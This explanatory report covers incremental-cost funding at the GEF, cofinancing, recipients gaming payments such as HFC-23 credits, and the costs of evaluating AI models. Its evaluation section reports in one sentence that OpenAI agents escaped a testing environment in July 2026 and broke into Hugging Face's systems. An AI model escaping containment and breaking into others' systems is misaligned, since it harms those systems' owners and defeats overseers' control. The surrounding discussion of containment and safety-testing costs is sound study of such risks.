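Biodiversity projects often paid for training, planning or better management of a protected area. A ministry might have no separate budget for these, or might not want to disclose it. The 1996 method also assumed that a country already had a development project for the GEF to add to. Many biodiversity projects began as ideas for the GEF to fund, so analysts had no earlier project cost to subtract. An AI developer's safety staff may present a similar problem, since their work has no obvious substitute with a market price.

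The quality scores only partly support this explanation. Climate projects met an adequate standard on 62 per cent of the criteria, compared with 53 per cent for biodiversity and 40 per cent for shared waters. But projects that combined several fields scored 84 per cent, which the explanation does not predict. The gap between climate and biodiversity is fairly small, perhaps because many climate projects had moved from buying equipment to training people and developing markets.

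Another difficulty was that local and global benefits often came from the same activity. In 1996 the World Bank paid for a detailed economic study of a forest project in Ghana. It found that most of the incremental cost would fall on villagers, who would lose access to the forest. According to GEF IEO, the GEF's Secretariat rejected this analysis and asked the Bank to remove it. The Bank replaced it with one that assigned most of the costs to national institutions. The project later missed many of its conservation goals.

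The villagers' losses were a cost of protecting the forest, and the 1996 policy explicitly included such indirect costs. It is less certain that omitting them caused the project to fail, because the evaluators relied on the accounts of people involved and did not test other explanations.

The GEF made a similar decision about public transport projects in Ghana and Vietnam. Planners wanted to include better pavements and traffic management so that more people in Accra and Hanoi would use buses, which would reduce emissions. Some Council members objected that these measures had local benefits, and the planners removed the measures. But if a better pavement persuades people to stop driving, its cost is part of the cost of reducing emissions, even though it also benefits pedestrians.

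### Reasoning without the calculation

The evaluators recommended that the GEF drop the calculation and keep what they called incremental reasoning, which means asking, when a project is still an idea, what would happen without the GEF and what global benefit its money would add. They considered this principle "alive and well" because most projects had clear global objectives and designs adjusted to meet them. They believed the early discussions about the baseline and the expected benefits made GEF funding incremental, and the later calculation contributed nothing.

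This defence is only partly convincing. A project can have an excellent global objective and still pay for something that a government would have done anyway. The same evaluation found that more than half of the projects lacked enough evidence that the GEF's money was additional. It also noted that the GEF had never defined incremental reasoning. The evaluators had good evidence that the calculation did not work but much less to show that incremental reasoning was effective.

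The GEF's managers accepted the recommendation. In the GEF's *Management Response* (2006), the Secretariat proposed that the existing calculation "be scrapped" and rejected the idea of a single replacement for all fields. A method that suited technology, it argued, could not deal with the interactions involved in managing natural resources. Instead, staff would ask:

- What programmes already address the problem, and how much does the country invest in them?
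- What is missing, and what would the GEF add?
- What global benefits should result?
- How does the project fit the GEF's strategy and contribute to its targets?

The Secretariat also pointed out that the evaluators had not found that poor calculations harmed the GEF's overall performance. This is weak reassurance, since the evaluation examined how people prepared proposals and did not set out to compare the results of good and bad calculations.

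By then the GEF had another reason to lose interest in the calculation. It had started to limit how much each country could receive for biodiversity and climate change over four years, based mainly on the country's potential for global benefits and the quality of its governance. Once a country had a fixed allocation, a larger incremental cost for one project could not increase its total funding.

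New guidelines followed in June 2007, and the GEF's *Guidelines for Project Financing* (2011) summarises the steps. The applicant describes business as usual, identifies the global benefits of the proposed project, and explains why the GEF should be involved. The GEF then considers how much others can pay and agrees on an amount with the country and the agency.

The 2011 document also brought back some of the numbers by asking for quantitative estimates of the baseline. It acknowledged that the GEF had historically paid more than a strict incremental analysis would allow, partly to encourage countries to try new things. It promised "a more rigorous approach" after two decades of flexibility.

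The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *An Evaluative Approach to Assessing the GEF's Additionality* (2020) reports that 72 per cent of the past projects reviewed explained their incremental reasoning, though often in generic terms. About 40 per cent had no quantitative environmental baseline when they sought final approval, which makes it difficult to tell afterwards how much of an improvement came from the project.

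The office proposed that evaluators look for six kinds of additionality instead of a single cost figure. A project could show additionality by producing environmental benefits that would not otherwise have occurred, changing a law, strengthening an institution, attracting finance, improving people's livelihoods or introducing an innovation. The Council endorsed this framework in December 2018.

The framework covers benefits that the old calculation missed. If a small grant helps a ministry write a pollution law, the law may matter far more than the money spent drafting it. But with six kinds of benefit to choose from, evaluators are more likely to find at least one. The framework is also of limited use for setting a payment, because evaluators can use it to establish that a grant achieved something without learning how large the grant needed to be.

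### Does cofinancing show additionality?

After the GEF dropped the calculation, it relied more on cofinancing to show that its funding was additional. The 2007 evaluation had argued that the large share of money from other sources "in itself indicates that the GEF funding is additional". This is somewhat plausible, because a government that commits its own money to a project presumably wants it to succeed, and the GEF is less likely to be paying for the government's share.

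The same financial records can fit very different situations. In a hypothetical conservation project that costs $10 million, the GEF pays $4 million and the government pays $6 million.

| What the government would have spent on the project without the GEF | What the GEF's $4 million added to the project |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million |
| $6 million | $4 million |
| $10 million | Nothing |

In every case, the project reports $6 million of cofinancing and a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Only the government could know what it would otherwise have spent, and even it may not be sure. Even in the first case, the government might have taken its $6 million from another conservation project. The 2007 evaluators acknowledged this possibility and said they could not test it.

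The GEF's own definition of cofinancing adds to the problem, because the 2011 guidelines described it as "first and foremost" money for the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the GEF. Such money can show that the GEF is not paying for the baseline, but the GEF can hardly claim to have attracted it.

The GEF aims for $7 of cofinancing for each dollar it provides, and its partners have committed $138 billion since it began. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Cofinancing in the GEF* (2024) found that cofinancing brought more money to individual projects, but not necessarily more to environmental work as a whole. Organisations with an environmental mandate contributed about $1.25 for every dollar from the GEF, and they would probably have spent that money on the environment anyway. Private companies often paid ordinary business costs while the GEF covered the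 extra cost of environmental benefits.

Contributors to 118 completed projects also failed to deliver 34 per cent of their individual commitments, including 55 per cent of the loans they had promised. The total still reached 102 per cent of the amount promised, because some contributors paid more than they had pledged and new ones joined. But the new contributions often lacked proper documents, so it was hard to confirm that they were genuine or had helped the project.

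The evaluators then found that projects that received all of their promised cofinancing scored 0.3 points higher on a six-point scale of outcomes, even after they adjusted for factors such as project size and national income. This could mean that the extra money helped, or that well-run projects find it easier to keep their contributors.

The evaluators read reports on 20 unsuccessful projects that had received less than a quarter of their expected cofinancing. According to the reports, the missing money was a cause of the poor results in half of these projects. The evaluators also read reports on 20 successful projects with a similar recorded shortfall. In six of these, most of the promised cofinancing had never been essential. In five others, all run by the World Bank, the money had arrived but was missing from the reports. Most of the rest had incomplete or incorrect records.

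Cofinancing can therefore be necessary for a project, but a high cofinancing ratio does not prove that the project needed it. The GEF's 2003 policy described cofinancing as "essential" to a project's objectives, whereas the 2014 and 2018 policies require only that it "supports" them. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, none of the three policies adequately addresses whether the project could go ahead without cofinancing.

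The amount of cofinancing reported for a project can depend heavily on how cofinancing is defined. For a bond to protect rhinos, the World Bank raised $150 million from investors and put it into its ordinary business. The investors gave up $9.2 million in interest, which paid for conservation, and the GEF agreed to pay them if the rhino population grew. The cofinancing could be either $159.2 million or $9.2 million, depending on whether it includes the money that the World Bank invested elsewhere, but the amount spent on conservation is the same.

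Aiming for large cofinancing ratios can also lead a fund to choose the wrong projects. Solar farms and other projects that earn revenue attract investors more easily than training or legal reform, even when the training or reform depends more on a grant. The Green Climate Fund, which supports similar work, welcomes cofinancing but has no target for it, because it does not assume that spending less of its own money produces better results for the climate.

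The 2024 evaluation recommended that the GEF set precise rules for which contributions count and check that its targets are realistic. In talks on the GEF's 2026–2030 budget, donors still wanted more cofinancing. The GEF's *Co-Chairs Summary* (2026) reports broad support in January 2026 for measures to increase it, along with calls for more flexibility on management costs in the poorest countries and small island states. In an earlier draft, the GEF (2025) dropped a proposal for outcomes-based approaches, which link funding to results, because few participants supported it.

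Also in 2026, the GEF Independent Evaluation Office presented a revised evaluation policy with stronger safeguards for independent evaluation. Donors have continued to contribute without the incremental cost calculation. According to the GEF, their pledges for the new budget had passed $4.5 billion by November 2026.

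## How have recipients gamed payments of this kind?

The clearest cases come from carbon markets, where some chemical plants produced more of a waste gas while they could earn credits for destroying it. Chinese tax records also show companies relabelling ordinary expenses as research. The evidence from the ozone treaty is weaker. Developing countries have reported some puzzling figures, and someone in eastern China used a banned chemical after a funded phase-out, but neither proves that a company cheated the Multilateral Fund.

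### Four ways to raise a payment

Suppose a factory spends $10 million on a cleaner process that replaces $6 million of ordinary spending. Its true incremental cost is $4 million. If a fund pays reported cost minus reported baseline, the factory can get too much money in four ways.

| What the factory does | Payment ($ million) | Overpayment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
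| Adds $1 million to its costs | 11 − 6 = 5 | 1 |
| Takes $1 million off its baseline | 10 − 5 = 5 | 1 |
| Relabels $1 million of office costs as part of the project | 11 − 6 = 5 | 1 |
| Waits for a grant, though it had already decided to switch | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |

In the last row the true baseline is $10 million, so the factory should receive nothing. Waiting can also do direct harm, because the factory keeps polluting until the money arrives.

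An auditor can find a false invoice. Relabelled office costs are harder to find because the company really did spend the money, and no auditor can check a baseline directly. This matters for deterrence. If an auditor catches an exaggeration of x with probability p, and the fund then refuses the extra money and imposes a fine F, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p)x > pF

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a $1 million exaggeration is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $9 million. An international fund would struggle to collect such a fine, and the chance of detecting a false baseline may be close to zero.

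### Cost-plus and fixed-price payments

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a similar problem in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). A government can see what a contractor spent, but not how cheaply the contractor could have done the work. Many of the contracts they consider have the form

payment = A + sC

where A is a fixed sum, C is the contractor's cost and s is the share of the cost that the government reimburses. A cost-plus contract sets s at 1. A fixed-price contract sets s at 0.

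If a factory can cut its project cost from $10 million to $8 million by finding cheaper suppliers, it gains nothing under cost-plus payment, so it may not bother. Under a fixed price, it keeps the $2 million it saves. But a fund that doesn't know each factory's costs has to set the price high enough to cover the expensive ones. At a price of $10 million, a factory that can do the work for $5 million receives a windfall of $5 million.

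Laffont and Tirole's solution is to offer a choice between a contract with a large fixed sum and little reimbursement and one with a smaller fixed sum and more reimbursement. A factory that knows its costs are low prefers the first, and a factory with high costs prefers the second. The low-cost factory still keeps some windfall, because otherwise it would pretend to have high costs.

The Multilateral Fund reimburses listed costs up to a limit per kilogram. A factory whose costs are below the limit has little reason to save money, while one above it pays every extra dollar itself.

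### Relabelled research in China

Reimbursement also rewards recipients for relabelling other spending as reimbursable. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) estimates how much relabelling occurs under a Chinese tax break that taxes qualifying high-tech companies at 15 per cent instead of 25 per cent. To qualify, a company must spend at least 3 per cent of its sales on research if it is large, 4 per cent if it is medium-sized and 6 per cent if it is small.

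A large company with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million might spend 7.5 million on research, or 2.5 per cent of sales. If it relabels 1.5 million yuan of administrative expenses as research, it reaches 3 per cent and saves about 3 million yuan a year in tax.

The researchers used administrative tax records to look for signs of relabelling around each threshold. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the minimum. At the same point, other administrative expenses fell sharply relative to sales, as would be expected if companies had relabelled some of those expenses as research. The researchers fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending.

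That figure depends on the model, and a sharp threshold may encourage more relabelling than a grant that rises gradually with cost. The study also found that the tax break produced some real research. In its simulations, a threshold worked better than an ordinary research tax credit when relabelling was common, probably because every relabelled yuan earns money under a tax credit. An AI developer whose engineers worked on both safety and products could similarly relabel product work as safety work.

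### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce HFC-23 as waste. Until the mid-2000s, most plants in developing countries released this strong greenhouse gas into the air. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, let them earn credits by burning it instead. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and industrialised countries could buy credits to help meet their targets. This market was separate from the grants made by the Multilateral Fund and the GEF.

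The scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The UN climate secretariat worked out the economics in UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005). At a waste rate of 2.9 per cent, a plant that makes one tonne of HCFC-22 also makes 29 kg of HFC-23, which earns about 335 credits:

335 credits × $5 − $175 for destruction = $1,500

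The tonne of HCFC-22 itself sold for $1,000 to $2,000. At $10 a credit, the profit from the waste rises to $3,175. In effect, the scheme paid a fixed price far above cost, and the recipient could influence how many units it had available to sell.

Some companies earned more from credits for destroying the waste gas than from selling their product. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest HCFC-22 producer, earned about $187 million from credits in the 2012 financial year and $15.5 million from refrigerant sales. The law professor Michael Wara estimated that the credits from all such projects would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million. China's government taxed the revenue at 65 per cent, so it also profited from a large supply of credits.

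The UN board that ran the scheme recognised the danger early. In 2004 it suspended its method for calculating HFC-23 credits and then restricted it to existing plants, so that nobody would build a plant for the sake of its waste. It also tied credits to each plant's history. Leaving out the small emissions from the destruction process, the formula was:

credits = 11,700 × min(Q, Q₀) × min(w, w₀)

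Q is the plant's yearly HCFC-22 output, and Q₀ is its highest yearly output in 2000–2004. The waste rate is w, and w₀ is the lower of 3 per cent and the plant's lowest yearly rate in the same period.

A plant could not earn more by letting its waste rate rise above w₀, but it lost money if the rate fell below w₀. A plant making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with a w₀ of 3 per cent would lose 1,755,000 credits a year if better operation halved its waste. At $10 each, those credits would be worth more than $17 million, compared with $15 million from selling all its HCFC-22 at $1.50 per kg.

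### What the plant data showed

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found from project data that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits. Their HCFC-22 output also appeared to depend mainly on the scheme's rules.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to change the method, contains similar data for individual plants. Before the scheme, yearly waste rates ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent. Once credits began, 11 of the 17 projects that received them kept their rates at or just above their own cut-offs. Two other plants reached their yearly output limit early and then reported on periods in which they could earn no credits. Both had much lower waste rates in those periods, one as low as 1.1 per cent.

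Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit. It then cut production, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

The comparison within the same plant is strong evidence, because the owner and equipment stayed the same while the reward changed. But only two plants allowed this comparison, and some others behaved quite differently. At three projects the waste rate sometimes fell below the cut-off, so they earned fewer credits.

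The UN board's technical panel reviewed the allegations. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* concludes that they were correct for specific plants but not for all plants. For example, a plant that stopped after reaching its limit might have scheduled its annual maintenance for that time. The panel also found a simpler loophole. Companies could measure the HFC-23 in their waste several times and choose the result they preferred.

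It is less certain that companies inflated their baselines. They could have, because the programme became public in 2003 and the board set the limits using output up to the end of 2004. If a plant's output peaked in 2004, each extra tonne of HCFC-22 it made that year raised its limit by a tonne a year for at least seven years. At $1,500 a tonne, that is worth at least $10,500. Output did peak in the last baseline year at 14 of the 19 plants, but the panel called this "not conclusive" because demand was growing and some plants had converted from CFCs to HCFCs.

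Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) argue in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that critics had counted only the undeserved credits. Plants also destroyed HFC-23 for which the historical limits gave them no credit. In the middle scenario of a model of 12 projects in China and Mexico, plants earned credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 without a real reduction, about 14 per cent of the total. They also made real reductions of 5,941 tonnes without earning credits, so the two amounts almost cancelled out.

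This result depends heavily on what the plants would have done otherwise. If they would have gradually installed destruction equipment anyway, undeserved credits exceeded uncredited reductions by 7,977 tonnes. If their waste would have kept growing, uncredited reductions exceeded undeserved credits by 34,000 tonnes. Atmospheric data support the view that the scheme did some good, because global HFC-23 emissions fell from 14,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009. Even if the climate gained, the buyers paid many times what destroying the gas cost.

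### The 2011 rule change

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a published comment on Schneider's article, argued that a better baseline would not be enough. Suppose a plant that exists only because of the credits would emit 100 tonnes without destruction equipment and 1 tonne with it. The board would prefer that the plant not operate. But once it is running, it will emit 100 tonnes if the board refuses credits and 1 tonne if the board grants them, so the board grants them. The owner expects this and starts production.

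Calel concluded that the board could not credibly threaten to withhold credits. This explains well why funders find it hard to refuse a polluter, but it only partly fits the HFC-23 scheme, because the board had already excluded new plants. The board also adopted a stricter method in November 2011, four months after Calel's comment, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The new method cut the maximum waste rate from 3 to 1 per cent.

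A 1 per cent limit removes the reward for extra waste because it is lower than any rate the plants had achieved. A plant that reduces its rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent loses no credits. It can still afford to destroy the gas, since each tonne of HCFC-22 earns about 117 credits, worth $585 at $5 each, and destruction costs at most $175. Carbon Market Watch had proposed an even lower limit of 0.2 per cent. The board could have chosen a low limit much earlier, because the chemical company DuPont told its panel in 2004 that an American plant had kept its waste below 1.4 per cent.

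Even a small exception could have brought the problem back. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* considers a limit of 1.2 per cent for companies that also destroyed HFC-23 from production lines outside the scheme. In its example, a company must destroy HFC-23 equivalent to 702,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to qualify, but its small outside line produces only 468,000. The company could make up the difference by raising that line's waste rate from 2 to 3 per cent. (The panel's note gives 2.5 per cent instead of 3, but that does not match its other figures.) The panel proposed a minimum size for such lines and a deduction for any HFC-23 that escaped from them.

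The new limit was never fully tested. It applied to existing projects only when they renewed their crediting periods, mostly from 2013 onwards. By then the European Union, the largest buyer, had banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market.

Calel also supported another of Schneider's proposals, to pay for destruction directly through a multilateral fund. The Multilateral Fund later did this at Quimobásicos, a Mexican plant that was one of the two whose waste fell when credits were unavailable. The plant had earned an estimated $136.2 million from credits in 2006–2011, and in 2021 the Fund approved $3.8 million to control its emissions. The amounts are not directly comparable, since the plant had destroyed the gas before, but a grant based on costs gives a company much less reason to produce extra waste than credits do.

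### The Russian plants

Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's other credit scheme, covered projects in industrialised countries. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of three projects that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another strong greenhouse gas, at two Russian chemical sites. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes the results.

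Two of the projects originally used the CDM's historical limits but abandoned them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. Their waste production jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011. The third project never had such limits, and its waste also rose well above historical levels. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, not from making more of the useful product. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that SF6 waste at one plant reached 16.9 per cent of useful output, up from 2 per cent.

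Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of the credits issued for periods without the limits.

The companies also rewrote their projects' baselines. The original documents stated that the sites had destroyed some HFC-23 before the credits began. In 2011 the companies declared this information inaccurate and replaced it with a statement that they had destroyed none. One auditing firm had confirmed the first version. Another confirmed the second, and also missed reports in which a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it generated.

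Kollmuss told journalists that researchers "can not prove the fraud", according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. The researchers had no evidence of what managers intended. But waste rose at each facility just when extra waste began to earn credits, and it stayed high, which is hard to explain as an accident. The jump after June 2011 is the best evidence that historical caps can restrain recipients, because the same plants operated with and without caps.

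Russia had little reason to stop this. It had far more emission allowances than it needed, so issuing undeserved credits did not force it to cut emissions elsewhere. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that host countries issued 97 per cent of the scheme's credits without international supervision.

### Suspicious figures under the ozone treaty

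The Multilateral Fund's published record contains no comparable case of proven gaming, though some of the treaty's figures are odd. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that HCFC production exceeded reported consumption in every year from 2014 to 2024. The surplus totalled 19,976 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, which would supply developing countries for 1.7 years at their 2025 limit.

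The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a surplus means that developing countries as a group reported exporting more than they imported. Sales to industrialised countries could explain some of the surplus, but those countries had almost entirely phased out HCFCs by 2020. Smuggling and poor customs records would also produce a surplus. None of these would be evidence that a company had exaggerated its costs to the Fund.

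The HFC limits offer a more obvious opportunity for gaming. In 2016 the parties chose 2020–2022 as the baseline years for most developing countries, so governments and importers knew in advance that higher figures for those years would mean higher limits and larger payments for the repair trade. A cut-off date for factories does not prevent a country from importing more during the baseline years.

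The Environmental Investigation Agency found unusually large increases or swings during the baseline years in several countries seeking approval for HFC plans in late 2025. Five of the 11 countries it compared used less in 2024 than their baseline-year average. Stockpiling by importers would produce this pattern, but so would irregular shipments to small markets. Somalia asked to correct its 2022 figure, which would raise its baseline by 16 per cent, but agreed to keep its existing target for 2029.

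Three countries also reported 2024 consumption almost exactly equal to their limits. Angola's figure was 19 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below its limit of 3,878,000. This could happen because a government issued import licences for its whole limit and importers used them all, or because an official adjusted the figures to show compliance.

Much of the slack in the HFC limits comes from the formula the parties agreed to, which a country can benefit from without gaming anything. The formula adds 65 per cent of a country's old HCFC baseline to its average HFC use, to allow for factories and repair shops that still had to switch from HCFCs. But in 2020–2022, developing countries were using only about 41 per cent of their old HCFC baselines. Botswana's HFC baseline is two and a half times its average HFC use in those years.

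### CFC-11 and independent measurement

Countries were supposed to stop producing CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, by 2010. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* dates a new rise in emissions to 2013. Scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners and journalists found foam manufacturers using the chemical. Chinese inspectors confirmed that some factories had banned substances, but reported only very small amounts.

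*Chilling News*, by the American environmental group NRDC, notes that many Chinese companies had received help from the Multilateral Fund to stop using CFCs. Someone clearly broke the ban, but the emissions data cannot show whether the users had received grants. A funded factory might have gone back to CFCs, or a new workshop might have bought them illegally. Even in the first case, the factory could have made an accurate cost claim and broken its promise only after the Fund paid.

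Independent measurement worked in this case, although scientists did not report the rise until 2018. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used new atmospheric measurements and found evidence of a successful phase-out of a related chemical.

HFC-23 has been harder to trace. Atmospheric data imply global emissions of about 13,900 tonnes in 2022, but known sources account for at most 3,540 tonnes a year. The treaty's scientific panel attributes between 20 and 50 per cent of the gap for 2015–2022 to unreported emissions from China. Regional measurements are lacking for India, Russia and the United States, which also make large amounts of HCFC-22.

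Meters inside the plants could help. In 2011 the CDM's panel put their cost at about $20,000 each, a small sum next to the value of the credits. IGSD (2024) reports that China now requires companies generating large quantities of HFC-23 to install automatic monitors connected to a government system. An international funder would also need access to the meter data, but as of October 2024 China had not shared even its domestic atmospheric measurements with scientists in other countries.

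## What does it cost to evaluate an advanced AI model?

Running one AI model through a published test usually costs between a few dollars and $10,000, mostly for computing. Paying the people who write the tests and judge the results can cost far more, but evaluators seldom publish those costs. Even the computing cost is hard to fix in advance, because a model often shows more ability when evaluators let it work for longer.

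### What the money pays for

PaperBench, a test from the AI company OpenAI, involves most of the usual costs. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports that writing the marking criteria took more time than any other part of building the test. Each paper took an expert several full days, spread over weeks of drafting and review with one of the paper's authors. If an expert costs $1,000 a day and needs five days per paper, the criteria cost $100,000 before anyone tests a model.

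Running the test is much cheaper. OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in fees for a 12-hour attempt at one paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A second model marked the attempts for $66 each, or $1,320 in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts one complete evaluation at about $9,500.

A human expert would need tens of hours to mark a single attempt. The automated marker is less accurate than an expert, and switching to o1 as the marker raised the cost from $66 to $830 per paper but improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

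To measure how well people could do the same work, OpenAI also recruited eight machine learning PhD students and graduates, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked part-time, and the best had up to four weeks. Their pay comes on top of the $9,500, although OpenAI can reuse the results when it tests later models.

Evaluators also need separate, secure computers so that an agent cannot damage anything outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Containing such agents takes staff as well as computers, and published test costs rarely include either.

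### Capability tests

The largest public set of cost records comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a common scoring method. The tests took 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, and cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run.

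That total leaves out much of the labour. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take one person a week. The team wrote software to run tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time from weeks to hours. It also had to discard one agent's results after expensive runs because the agent's instructions had leaked test data.

The Hugging Face article compares the cost of testing one model or agent on several benchmarks:

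| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one evaluation ($) |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service requests | 0.31–180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | 4–1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | 7.80–2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research problems | 140–840 (chip hire only) |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning contests | about 5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers | about 9,500 |

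Much of the variation in cost within each row comes from the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens of input, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and decides when it should retry or stop. The article cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic that compared agent set-ups and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks.

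A more expensive set-up does not always score higher. On a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 to run and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another, with a different model and scaffold, cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. A fund that reimbursed whatever an evaluator spent could therefore pay nine times as much for a slightly lower score.

Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task, which can overstate how reliable an agent is. In one example from the article, an agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time on single attempts but completed only 25 per cent of tasks on all eight attempts. Repeating the whole HAL study eight times would raise its cost to roughly $320,000.

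An evaluator who only wants to rank agents can save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and left the rankings largely intact, but made predictions of the agents' scores much less reliable. A safety regulator usually needs the score, because a model that ranks tenth may still be able to help someone break into a power station. The method also leaves out the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which may be the ones the regulator cares about most.

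### Tests of dangerous abilities

HAL's benchmarks measure useful skills such as repairing software and answering customers. PaperBench is closer to a safety test, because OpenAI can use it to judge whether a model could carry out AI research by itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods for evaluating misuse risk: automated tests, experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials with human participants.

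The best cost figures are for automated hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, let models use up to 50 million tokens per run. Its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum of less than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, paid under $1 for easy challenges and nearly $100 for some of the hardest.

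Published token prices give a similar result. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 for input that the system has stored from earlier in the run, and $25 for output. If a run uses 45 million stored tokens, 4.5 million new input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens, the cost is:

45 × $0.50 + 4.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $25 = $57.50

Writing harder tests can cost far more than running them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that clients asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. EquiStamp's chief executive said the company would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $500,000 to $1 million for ten. Each flaw would lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it. One AI company thought buying flaws was unnecessary because its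 model could find new ones on its own.

Human trials are probably the most expensive of the three methods. They measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person compared with other tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights that produced usable data from 527 teams. The teams wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with either a model or only an ordinary search engine. Separate panels of technical and security experts marked the plans without knowing which teams had used the model. The trial confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological attacks.

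If recruiting and paying each team and marking its work cost $1,000, a trial of this size would cost $527,000. That rate is an assumption, but even at $200 per team the total would exceed $100,000.

A smaller trial costs less but gives less precise results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial included no laboratory work, and one unusual result strongly affected the averages. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion.

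The uncertainty in the difference between two equal groups is roughly

standard error = s × √(2/n)

where s is how much individual scores vary and n is the number of people in each group. With ten people per group, the standard error is 0.45s. With 250, it is 0.09s, so a fund would pay for 25 times as many people to get an answer five times as precise.

It would also be hard to set one price for such trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that trials with expert participants are not standardised and that outsiders cannot replicate them. Two trials with the same name may differ in participants, tasks and length.

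### Why the bill has no natural ceiling

AISI and Irregular found that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times more tokens than hacking tests usually allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled.

AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

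Later work suggests the problem is growing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones. Tasks that take a human an hour took models millions of tokens, and tasks that take a week took billions. At $57.50 per 50 million tokens, one attempt that uses a billion tokens would cost $1,150.

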